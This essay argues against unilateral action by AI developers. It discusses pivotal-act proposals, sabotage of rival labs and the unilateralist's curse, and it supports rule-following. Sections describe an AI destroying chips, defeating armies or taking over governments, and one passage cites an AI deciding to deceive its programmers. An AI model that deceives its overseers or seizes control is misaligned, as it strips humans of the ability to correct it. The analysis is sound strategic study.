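John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote the reply that did most to clarify the dispute. He said Critch had listed problems with acting alone but had not compared them with the problems of getting governments to act. His test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous to study them. People had proposed plenty of regulations and seen frightening demonstrations, yet governments had not banned it. He argued that AI should be harder to regulate, because plagues are easy to understand and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research.

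Critch responded that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the years of intending it that would come first. Wentworth said he had allowed for this. He thought aiming to act alone would raise the chance of a successful pivotal act "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after other players had reacted.

The claim implies that the governments' chance of success is below 1%, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and no probability can exceed 1. If the lab's own chance were only 10%, the governments' would have to be below 0.1%. One precedent from biology cannot support that much confidence about world politics. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, although he still expected no ban.

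The comparison also has to include the chance that the lab's AGI is safe. Let *a* be the chance that lab A's AGI is aligned, given the hurry that its plan has provoked. Let *e* be the chance that lab A, with an aligned AGI, stops every other project and withstands the response. Let *g* be the chance that governments halt dangerous projects in time if lab A works with them instead. If failure is fatal on either route, acting alone is the better bet only when

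*a* × *e* > *g*.

Wentworth's argument is mainly about *e* and *g*. But the lab's plan depends on having solved alignment, while a government halt could work even if nobody had. If *a* is 5% and *e* is 50%, their product is 2.5%, so the political route is better if its chance of success is above 2.5%.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point against Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky himself held that building an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act runs an overwhelming risk of destroying the world. Christiano argued that preferring this route to ordinary political influence "requires extreme confidence about details of the policy situation", and that Yudkowsky did not seem to know those details well enough. Christiano agreed that a successful policy would be unusual by historical standards, but thought it much more likely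 than survival was on Yudkowsky's estimates.

Christiano also doubted that any single act has to be decisive. Aligned AI systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. Each would lower the risk somewhat. Yudkowsky answers that partial measures don't stop the next developer, and that one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, several small improvements may add up to very little. Whether he is right depends on whether a world full of well-defended systems could contain one bad AI, and nobody has shown that it could or that it couldn't.

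Supporters of the pivotal act would have to show that *e* is high and that *a* stays high in a race that their own plan has made worse. Critics would have to describe a political route with a better chance of success, and explain why it would work when the attempt to ban gain-of-function research did not. One commenter suggested that it might work because dangerous viruses threaten individuals more than they threaten governments, whereas an AI that could visibly overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. This seems plausible, though a government that feared such an AI might seize it and keep it.

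Another participant in the discussion proposed that a lab lobby governments first and keep force in reserve. The participant recognised that this plan depends heavily on when the lab gives up on governments, and that an impatient lab might do so almost at once. The plan would also provoke much of the same fear, since lab B cannot know how patient lab A will be.

### What happens after the chips are destroyed

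As one critic in the same exchange pointed out, even if lab A's attack on the world's AI chips succeeded completely, every government on Earth would then regard the lab as an enemy. Unless it could defend itself militarily, they would destroy it, rebuild the chip factories, and carry on in a more hostile world. So the lab would need an AI that could defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, it would probably also have to take over government or persuade existing governments to follow its agenda. An AI that could do all this safely would be about as hard to build as one that could be trusted with everything, but the pivotal act was supposed to require only a more limited AI.

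Wentworth conceded that destroying chips would not be pivotal unless the lab could also stop people from making new ones. He thought a lab might manage this without military power, for example through AI-driven propaganda that did not provoke governments, but he did not present this as a realistic plan. The critic replied that controlling the world through propaganda was just another way of governing it. Preventing new chips would also be hard, because engineers could redesign their hardware to escape whatever rule the lab's AI was enforcing.

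In another discussion, Yudkowsky acknowledged a "sociological problem" that he did not know how to solve, though he thought it looked much less impossible than alignment. He did not expect the owners of any big lab, or its local government, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. The best he could imagine was something like an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the government of Singapore. A sceptic replied that larger states would be strongly tempted to take the AGI from such a small country.

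Christiano thinks the political problem is more serious than that. A lab with overwhelming power might intend only to restrict powerful computers, but the same power would let it "arbitrarily dictate a new world order". States would therefore be right to see it as a threat to their existence, even if its directors were sincere. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates both how strongly states would respond and how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret.

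This makes the pivotal act much harder to justify than the sabotage of one data centre. Lab B might be able to rebuild after sabotage, and lab A would still be subject to the law. After a pivotal act, if the people responsible had misjudged the danger or their own AGI, they might be the only ones able to correct the mistake.

### Whether anyone still holds the view

Critch wrote in 2022 that he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view. MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with the idea, has since changed its strategy. MIRI (2024) announced that since 2023 it had been seeking an international agreement among major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but public discussion after the release of ChatGPT had made government action look more likely. MIRI still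 wanted to end the acute risk period, but it now hoped that humanity as a whole would do so, which is close to the change of wording that Critch had asked for.

Yudkowsky's more recent statements leave no special role for a careful lab. He told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better. "None of this makes a difference," he said, because the law should treat all the labs alike and shut them all down (The Decoder, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, 2025). Progress towards a shutdown has been slow. MIRI (2025) found its talks with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, but saw a long way to go before world leaders coordinated a response. By mid-2026 it was still making the case in public, and its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions a planned debate at Yale on whether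 to ban superintelligence.

People at the labs have been asking for outside help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an "existential debate" within OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go. It also quotes Hubinger's judgement that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These statements suggest that a lab that wanted to attempt a pivotal act would lack the trustworthy AI the plan depends on. They are weak evidence about whether any lab secretly intends one, since a lab that did would have every reason to hide it.

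People who still hold this view mainly hold it conditionally. In an online discussion of MIRI's old strategy, a researcher who had signed the 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, said that no one should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to build it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned system first, preferably one limited to particular tasks. The researcher thought such a system would be extremely difficult to make, and would want its design to withstand comprehensive scrutiny before anyone used it. Lab A would find it hard to arrange that scrutiny in secret, and if it did so openly, lab B and every government would learn what the system was for.

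## The statistical argument against acting alone

A developer who sabotages lab B and a lab that carries out a pivotal act both rely on their own estimate of the danger. Even if they are competent and mean well, there is a statistical reason to distrust that estimate. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any of several people could take a far-reaching step without the others' consent. If each acts whenever their own judgement favours it, the step will happen more often than it should, because one person's misjudgement is enough to make it happen.

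### How the excess arises

Suppose N people could each take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action has a true value V*, which is positive if the action would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*, but each person has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent of one another. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero.

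If V* is negative, everyone ought to refrain. A person does refrain as long as their error is no bigger than −V*, since a bigger one would lift the estimate above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. One person then refrains with probability F(−V*), and all N refrain with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability P that at least one person takes the harmful action is therefore

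P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

As an example, let V* be −1 and let the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so one person makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The risk grows quickly with the number of people who could act:

| People able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
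| 10 | 82% |

Each of the ten people in the last row judges exactly as well as the single person in the first, but nine people who correctly refrain cannot undo what the tenth has done. Overcaution matters much less, because a good action is missed only if everyone refrains. If V* is +1, the chance that all five people in a group wrongly refrain is only about 1 in 10,000.

People seldom mistake a harmful action for a good one when the harm is large compared with their errors in estimating it. At V* = −3, the chance that at least one of ten people will go ahead is only about 1%, but with a thousand people it is 74%.

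Bostrom and colleagues give historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a position more like that of lab A's developer. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. Other physicists may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, Rotblat began to fear a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

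### Why good motives do not help

The unilateralist's curse takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions. Several bidders each estimate what an object is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, when several people can each act alone, the most extreme estimate decides what happens. A unilateralist wants to benefit everyone rather than get a bargain, but that doesn't make their estimate more accurate.

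Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if people judge independently and are each right more often than not, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. But the highest estimate in the group becomes less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong. The curse therefore depends on how the group decides, and the same ten people could do very well if they voted.

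### Too much building and too much sabotage

Several labs may soon be able to launch an AI system that could escape control, and a launch requires only one of them to find the risk acceptable. An explainer also titled *The Unilateralist's Curse*, published on an effective altruism forum, describes four hypothetical well-meaning labs that put the chance of their AI killing everyone at 90%, 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Three hold back, and the most optimistic one launches. One lab could also launch alone if all four agreed on 0.1% but that lab cared less about the loss of future generations.

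This gives the developer at lab A a reason to distrust lab B. If lab B is going ahead where other labs have held back, it probably has the most optimistic estimate of the group, and that estimate is probably too optimistic.

But the same reasoning applies to the developer. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also affects spoiling, where any one person can block what others want, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can by vetoing a resolution. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, applies the point to censorship: if any one of several reviewers can block an article, the most easily alarmed reviewer decides what people may read. Likewise, if anyone who fears lab B's project may sabotage it, the most frightened person decides whether it continues.

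The excess could be larger for sabotage than for building, because more people are in a position to sabotage a frontier system. Building one takes a large company, but a single employee might be able to damage one. Opinions also vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites survey data in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. The others gave less, so many competent people must be badly overestimating or underestimating the risk.

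An experiment in Bologna suggests that the excesses of frightened researchers and reckless labs would not cancel out. In the experiment, reported in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020), students worked in two-person teams, six teams to a group. Each team chose how much to pay towards a shared total and lost money if the total missed that team's own target, which was 2, 6 or 10. The best total for the group was 6. When teams could only add to the total, those with the highest target pushed it to an average of 9.8, and groups earned 82% of the best possible amount.

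In another version, teams could also pay to reduce the total. The average total was 5.97, almost exactly the ideal of 6, but earnings fell to 34% of the best possible. Teams spent money undoing each other's work, and the total varied so much from round to round that it hit 6 in only about 4% of cases. This is only an indirect test of the curse, because the teams differed in what they wanted rather than in what they believed. But it shows that opposing interventions can balance on average and still leave nearly everyone worse off.

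Racing can also make labs take too much risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that striving to reach AGI first could cause a race to the bottom on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains part of the mechanism with a model in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally. In that model, the size of the harm does not affect each competitor's choice between waiting and going ahead. A lab in this position might launch even if it estimated the danger accurately, so correcting its judgement would not be enough to stop it.

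### Sharing the evidence

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good in this kind of situation should become less willing to act alone. The reduction should be just large enough that, if everyone made it, people would no longer be expected to act alone too often. They describe three ways to follow the principle. The simplest is for the people involved to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts.

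A case from 2019 shows that this approach can persuade one researcher not to publish, but its main weakness is that another group may publish anyway. OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy built his own copy and planned to publish it, but first invited counterarguments. In *Addendum*, Leahy explained that these discussions led him to keep the model private, partly because it might give somebody a shortcut to a more powerful one. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University had also copied GPT-2, and they announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they were releasing their version.

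The curse makes mistakes more likely, but it does not prove that the Brown group was wrong. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that training a model of that class from scratch by then cost only around $20, so secrecy could not have kept such models out of people's hands for long.

Discussion has other limits. The people who could act may not know who the others are, and sharing the information may itself be dangerous. People often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as the staff of labs A and B do. The developer cannot circulate a plan for sabotage, but can ask capable critics to examine the technical claim behind it, that lab B's system will escape control. A developer who has not done this has not tried the easiest remedy.

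### Correcting one's own estimate

A sufficiently rational person could correct for the curse without talking to anybody. An experienced bidder knows that winning an auction is a sign of having overestimated the object's value, and bids lower to allow for this.

For the developer, the equivalent is to consider when sabotage would make a difference. If somebody else would have stopped lab B anyway, the developer's act adds little. It is decisive only if everyone else who could have acted has chosen not to. In that case all of them have probably formed a lower estimate of the value of sabotage, which is evidence that the developer's own is too high. The developer should therefore work out the value of the act on the assumption that this has happened:

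P(V* | decisive) = P(decisive | V*) × P(V*) / P(decisive).

Here P(V*) is how likely each possible value seemed at the start, and P(V* | decisive) is how likely it seems once the developer assumes nobody else would act.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be in a simple case. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the action's true value, V*, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The error in each person's estimate has the same distribution, and everyone uses the same threshold for acting. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1.

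The higher threshold prevents most of the harmful actions and few of the beneficial ones. When V* is −1 and four people act on any positive estimate, at least one of them takes the harmful action 50% of the time. If they act only on estimates above 1, that falls to about 9%. When V* is +1, at least one of them still takes the beneficial action about 94% of the time under the higher threshold.

Applying this to a real case is much harder. The developer would have to know how many other people could sabotage lab B, how widely their opinions vary, and whether those people are making the same correction. If only the developer could do it, N is 1 and no correction is needed. The disagreement of lab B's engineers is still evidence against the developer's view, but only in the way that any expert's disagreement is.

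People also tend to correct too little for the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from an experiment by the economists Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, in which people bid on objects whose value only the seller knew. Where the curse applied, the average bid was 3.78, although a fully rational bidder would have offered about 3.00. In a version that required no correction, the average bid was 2.03, close to the rational 2.00. The bidders could handle the basic problem but did not allow enough for what a seller's acceptance revealed about an object's value. A frightened researcher who has never heard of the curse is unlikely to do better.

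*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a case in which each person sees a red or a green light, and green is a correct signal to act only 75% of the time. If several people can act, they do better when each of them responds to green lights only some of the time, at random. With five people and equal chances of a benefit or an equally large harm, the best rule is for each person to act on about 43% of green lights. Researchers probably would not agree to decide about sabotage this way.

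### Complying while disagreeing

Few people can do these calculations, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people could instead defer to others in how they act while still thinking what they like. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought."

Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would help in the model, because the outcome would depend on one ordinary judgement instead of the most extreme of several. A majority vote does better. With five people and V* = −1, a majority approves the harmful action about 3% of the time, whereas if each person decides alone, at least one of them takes it 58% of the time.

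More realistically, people could defer to existing laws and customs wherever the excess would disappear if everyone obeyed them. They could also create a new procedure. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. If a real vote is impossible, someone can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve. This works less well, since people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but it should still restrain those who know that their opinions are unusual.

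All these rules weigh against sabotage by the developer at lab A. The law forbids it, and few of the developer's peers would probably vote for it. Even researchers who think the danger is grave might vote against it because they expect it to fail.

Obeying the law may still leave lab B free to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when scientists obey only national laws. The country with the most favourable view of a dangerous project is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs between countries.

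Even so, an optimist who builds too readily and an alarmist who sabotages too readily can both make things worse. A rule that restrains only one of them still prevents that person's mistakes.

### Galileo and other mavericks

If the principle of conformity is sound, following it in the past should have made history go better, which is far from obvious. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues admitted that, under the principle, it seems Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called embarrassing. In the 2016 version they left out Galileo but still conceded that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them.

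One reply is that we may remember the successes better than the failures. Lone actors may also have been lucky, as an irrationally confident gambler can be. If all the bets on scientific progress depended on the same underlying facts, humanity may in effect have made one large bet and won. People may also once have been far too deferential to authority, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

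If the mavericks were lucky, researchers today should follow the principle anyway. But if the problem was excessive deference, and it still exists, the principle could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that excessive deference has largely disappeared from science, which now gives prizes for originality. However, *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023) starts from the observation that scientists generally face social pressure to conform, which affects how well they achieve their scientific aims. It is therefore unclear whether scientists now act alone too often or too rarely.

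The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most areas. It says that many forces already discourage such action, including instinctive conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters, so opponents of an action should point to specific harms rather than a general rule. Its heroes include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who rescued people from slavery; Oskar Schindler, who rescued people from the Holocaust; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

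Most of these people were in a very different position from a saboteur. Galileo and Semmelweis made claims that others could test and reject. Tubman and Schindler broke the law, but nobody needed a disputed forecast to see that the people they rescued were in danger. Petrov did have to judge under great uncertainty, but he chose to avoid setting off a drastic response. His example seems to support the engineer who doubts an alarm at least as much as the researcher who raises one.

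The essay also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the harms and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Yet in 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Until then, as far as anyone knew, only four governments had the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so whether or not they were right, they were altruists acting alone with weapons technology. AI that could threaten everyone seems to belong in the same exception, since a mistake could be very large and irreversible.

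### Who gets a vote

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the study presumably thought that nobody should leak it. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet, which many people would consider the wrong decision.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include more people. The American public had a large stake in the war and might have voted for disclosure. More generally, if three people can do something that would affect millions, it seems wrong to count only their votes. Limiting the vote to people with the means to act can also bias it, because those who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the means.

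A wider vote is also difficult because outsiders could not judge the secret study without reading it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. This solves the problem in theory, but it leaves the person imagining the vote largely free to choose the result. A developer convinced that lab B will kill everyone will naturally suppose that a fully informed public would agree.

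Even if the public would vote to stop lab B, it might not vote to let a private person sabotage it. Ellsberg's leak gave voters and Congress information they could use to make their own decision, whereas an attack on lab B would make the decision for them. The comparison therefore supports disclosure by worried researchers, which some laws protect, much better than it supports sabotage.

It is also unclear whether lab B should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to abide by a majority decision, while the fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others when it will not accept the same restraint. By this reasoning, lab B has a weak claim to vote on whether to stop if it would ignore a decision to stop. A developer who would sabotage lab B after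 losing the vote has a similarly weak claim.

Another objection is that conformity can strengthen groups that ought to be weaker. In 2013 Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss can wreck it by pulling out, and the rest of us are better off if they do so readily. If the bosses believed they were serving the common good and deferred to each other, the cartel would last longer. Davis similarly suspects that people sometimes invoke the curse to justify censorship when they really want to protect some group's power.

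The AI industry could misuse the principle in this way. If researchers at the frontier labs deferred only to one another, each might keep quiet about dangers that the public would want to know about. Including the public in the imagined vote would remove much of that excuse, but it would not authorize any one researcher to commit sabotage.

### What institutions already do

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks society often copes with the problem quite well. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even though rival chemists might have rejected it, because later trials should detect the dangers. Most new businesses fail, but society gains from having many people try. In such cases nobody has to correct their own judgement perfectly, because other people and procedures limit the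 damage.

Armstrong thinks people need to worry about the curse mainly where such protection is missing. It is missing for small chances of enormous harm, activities that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. Future AI has all these features. Rare disasters also leave little data, so people must rely on theoretical models, and their conclusions differ widely.

This argument applies more obviously to Lab B. If its system escapes control, no later stage of testing can correct the mistake, and Armstrong specifically advises large technology companies not to rely on their own first impression of an innovation. Sabotage, in contrast, is an old problem, and criminal law and courts are strong institutions against it. But they mostly respond after the damage is done, and they would do little to reverse the effects if an attack made the surviving labs more secretive.

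### When people make the same mistake

The figures in the table assume that people's errors are independent. But AI researchers read the same papers, work for the same few employers and learn from one another, so many of them are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

The curse is weaker when people's errors are correlated. If everyone's error were identical, ten people would behave like one, and the chance of a harmful action at V* = −1 would be 16% instead of 82%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two people's errors, it would be about 54%. A larger group still adds to the risk, but by less than the simple formula implies.

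Correlation also weakens the remedies. Voting works because some people's mistakes cancel out others', so it can't correct a mistake that the voters share. Davis describes bias across a whole community as a different and harder problem. If most AI researchers underestimate the danger because their careers depend on AI, a vote among them will favour lab B for a bad reason.

The developer's own circle has shared influences too, so shared influences among the majority are not an excuse for ignoring it. Ten colleagues who read the same essays on AI risk and eat lunch together do not provide ten independent opinions. One reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% of people take their view from a single guru. Their agreement amounts to little more than one opinion, while agreement among the other 10%, who follow many different teachers,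 could be much better evidence.

The same reader points to a method used by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. When forecasters who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, Tetlock treats it as more certain than any of them does. The developer could apply this by asking people with different employers and backgrounds, including some who don't fear AI in general, whether they also think lab B's system is dangerous. If they do, their agreement is much stronger evidence of danger than agreement among any number of worried friends.

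Independent thinking gives the group more information. The reader's advice is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A community that discouraged unusual opinions to prevent unusual actions would lose the variety that makes voting useful.

### When most people are too timid to act

The model also assumes that everyone acts on their judgement, but many people who think an action is right still won't take it. A commenter on the explainer *The Unilateralist’s Curse* argues that a slightly beneficial action may therefore need someone courageous to start it. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that our natural tendency to conform may already correct for the curse, in which case also adopting a principle of conformity would make us too cautious.

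Suppose that ten people could act, but each follows through on a favourable judgement only one time in twenty. At V* = −1, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action falls from 82% to about 8%. But at V* = +1, the chance that somebody takes the beneficial action falls from near certainty to about 35%. Such a group already fails to take the beneficial action about two times in three, so more conformity would be a mistake.

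Timidity also makes other people's restraint weaker evidence about the danger. The correction described earlier treats the fact that nobody else has sabotaged lab B as evidence that other people think sabotage would do harm. But they may agree with the developer and be afraid of prison or unwilling to break the law. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his alarm, so people who keep working at a lab don't necessarily think the danger is small.

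Whether this leaves room for more sabotage depends on how fear affects people. Fear that stops them at random prevents good and bad interventions alike, but fear that makes them demand a stronger case before they act works much like the higher threshold a rational person would adopt. If the prospect of prison raises the threshold to 2 for each of ten people, the harmful action happens only about 1% of the time, while the beneficial one still happens 82% of the time.

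The threat of prison probably gives most researchers a reason to be very sure before they consider sabotage, so an additional principle of conformity may change little for them. The threat has less effect on somebody who expects to die within a few years unless lab B stops. The people whom the law deters least are therefore likely to include those with the most extreme estimates of the danger.

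## The view that one should keep firm rules because one's reasoning may be corrupted

In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that people run on "corrupted hardware". Our brains evolved in a way that can make us sincerely believe we are breaking the rules for everyone's good when the main effect is to benefit ourselves. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this is a reason for restraint even for someone who is the only person able to act.

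### How a sincere belief can mislead

Yudkowsky's example is a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that the old rulers are corrupt and that the tribe needs someone better. Revolutionaries who win often behave much like the people they overthrew, and Yudkowsky thinks evolution can explain this. An ancestor who openly sought power to take more wives and feed his own children better would have attracted few followers, and he could not have hidden that motive reliably, because people are not perfect liars. One who truly believed in his cause would have been more convincing. If he then enjoyed power and used it for his family, he would have left more descendants without planning to betray anyone.

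If we inherited this tendency, the conviction that one must break a rule for the common good is weak evidence that one should, because people would easily form that conviction whether it was true or false. Yudkowsky therefore recommends ethical injunctions, rules that a person keeps even when they have concluded that breaking them would do good. *Ethical Injunctions*, also from 2008, gives the example of never murdering an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do, because if you think it is right, you are far more likely to have made a mistake.

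This is still an argument about consequences, because Yudkowsky thinks that people with brains like ours get better results by refusing to calculate the consequences of certain acts. Some of his readers saw a similarity to the two-level theory of the philosopher R. M. Hare, in which ordinary people follow simple moral rules because only an ideally rational "archangel" could safely judge each case afresh.

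The evolutionary story is plausible but speculative. One reader objected that it fails to explain Hitler and Stalin, who seem to have used their power to gain more power and hurt their enemies, and little of it to indulge themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI risk, doubts the premise that power corrupts, and suspects in *Does power corrupt?* that corrupt people seek power more often than power corrupts good people. If so, good people should seek power too, to offset the corrupt people who do.

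A reader of Cotra's essay replied that we do not know ourselves well enough for this. Someone might put their chance of misusing power at only 10%, but if people who would misuse power are much more likely to obtain it, the figure among those who succeed could be 30% to 50%. These people would have to be roughly four to nine times as likely as others to obtain power. That may be too high, but even a smaller difference would give ambitious people some reason to distrust themselves.

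It is less clear that this bias would lead anyone to sabotage, since a saboteur is more likely to go to prison than to gain power. It would more plausibly affect lab A's directors, who would profit from lab B's failure. Still, believing that only you can save the world makes you feel extremely important, and that feeling alone may distort your judgement, even if the act would ruin you.

### Why bias is harder to correct than random error

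Corrupted reasoning would bias estimates towards acts that make the person judging more important, whereas the errors behind the unilateralist's curse are random. Breaking into lab B would cast the developer as the saviour of humanity, a more important role than being one of many people who write to a regulator. The developer should therefore demand a better argument for the break-in than for the letter.

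In the earlier example of a harmful action with a value of −1, one person judging alone went ahead 16% of the time, and a majority vote of five people approved it about 3% of the time. If everyone's estimate were biased upward by 1, both figures would rise to 50%, so voting would no longer help.

Further reflection may not help either. People judge objections with the same reasoning that produced the conviction, and a clever person can find more arguments for what they already want to do. Yudkowsky noticed that people who think they have outgrown conventional ethics nearly always argue for looser rules rather than stricter ones. We would expect honest mistakes to go in both directions. This is only one person's observation, but anyone can check whether their own changes of mind follow the same pattern.

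### A base-rate example

If drastic action is rarely necessary, even a fairly reliable judge who concludes that it is necessary will usually be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers consider drastic action against a dangerous project on 10,000 occasions, and that it is necessary on 1% of them, or 100. They recognise 90 of these, but also wrongly judge action necessary on 5% of the other 9,900 occasions, or 495. They are therefore convinced 585 times and right on 90 of those occasions, or about 15%.

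In general, let *b* be the share of cases in which drastic action is necessary, *s* the chance of recognising such a case, and *f* the chance of a false alarm in any other case. The probability that a convinced person is right is

*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

| Drastic action is necessary in | Researchers recognise the need in | False alarms occur in | A convinced person is right |
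|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 90% | 5% | 15% of the time |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Getting better at recognising real emergencies makes almost no difference to the chance that a convinced person is right. The rate of false alarms matters much more, and corrupted reasoning would raise it. With the other numbers as in the first row, a convinced person is more likely right than wrong only if the false alarm rate is below about 0.9%, or if drastic action is necessary in more than about 5% of cases.

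The value *b* is the chance that a person's drastic action is necessary and would work, not the chance that a project is dangerous. Believing that most frontier projects are lethal is therefore not enough to justify setting *b* far above 5%. If other labs would soon finish the same system, or if a regulator would step in, *b* could be tiny even if every project were lethal.

A second opinion can help a great deal if it is independent. If a second judge is as accurate as the developer, makes unrelated errors, and is also convinced, the chance that drastic action is necessary rises from 15% to 77%. If the developer thinks it over again and always reaches the same answer, the chance stays at 15%, although the developer probably feels much surer.

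### Why the rule has to hold when one feels certain

One objection is that the developer could discount the case for sabotage to allow for corrupted reasoning, and go ahead if the case was still strong enough. Yudkowsky expected this objection and replied that reasoning about one's own bias can be corrupt too. A developer who needs the rule cannot reliably measure how far their own judgement has gone wrong, and would have to choose the size of the discount while already wanting to act.

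Yudkowsky compares the situation to an unfinished AI whose programmers are still correcting its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive them, its goals are probably faulty. The programmers would want it to shut down at once rather than work out whether shutting down was best, because the faulty goals would distort that calculation too. A person can do the equivalent by settling the rule in advance. Yudkowsky warns against waiting until you are really tempted before deciding whether you are wiser than your ethics.

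A rule against sabotage mainly restrains developers who feel certain that sabotage is right, so an exception for certainty would remove most of its effect. A developer who is only 60% sure may hesitate even without the rule. One who is 99% sure is more likely to go ahead, but if their reasoning is corrupted, they may feel just as sure in a false alarm as in a real emergency.

*Ethical Injunctions* gives another reason for firm rules, one that would apply even to a person with no selfish bias. Some actions are "black-swan bets", which may succeed several times and then fail disastrously for a reason the person never considered. Yudkowsky's main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may help someone for years, until it stops them from seeing a doctor about a lump. Lying to others is risky in a similar way, because the liar must keep protecting the lie from every fact that might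 expose it. A covert attack on lab B would require such lies, probably for years.

In one version of the trolley problem, you can save five people only by pushing one innocent person in front of a train, and the example assumes you know the push will work. Yudkowsky suggests replying that a being with reliable judgement should push, but that a human could never have that knowledge. He admits that this reply on its own is "a dodge", because people are sometimes forced to make such choices. But he keeps the rule for humans and exempts a well-designed AI, which would not have inherited our desire for power. The exemption would hardly cover a pivotal act, since humans would still have to decide that their AI was fit to carry one out.

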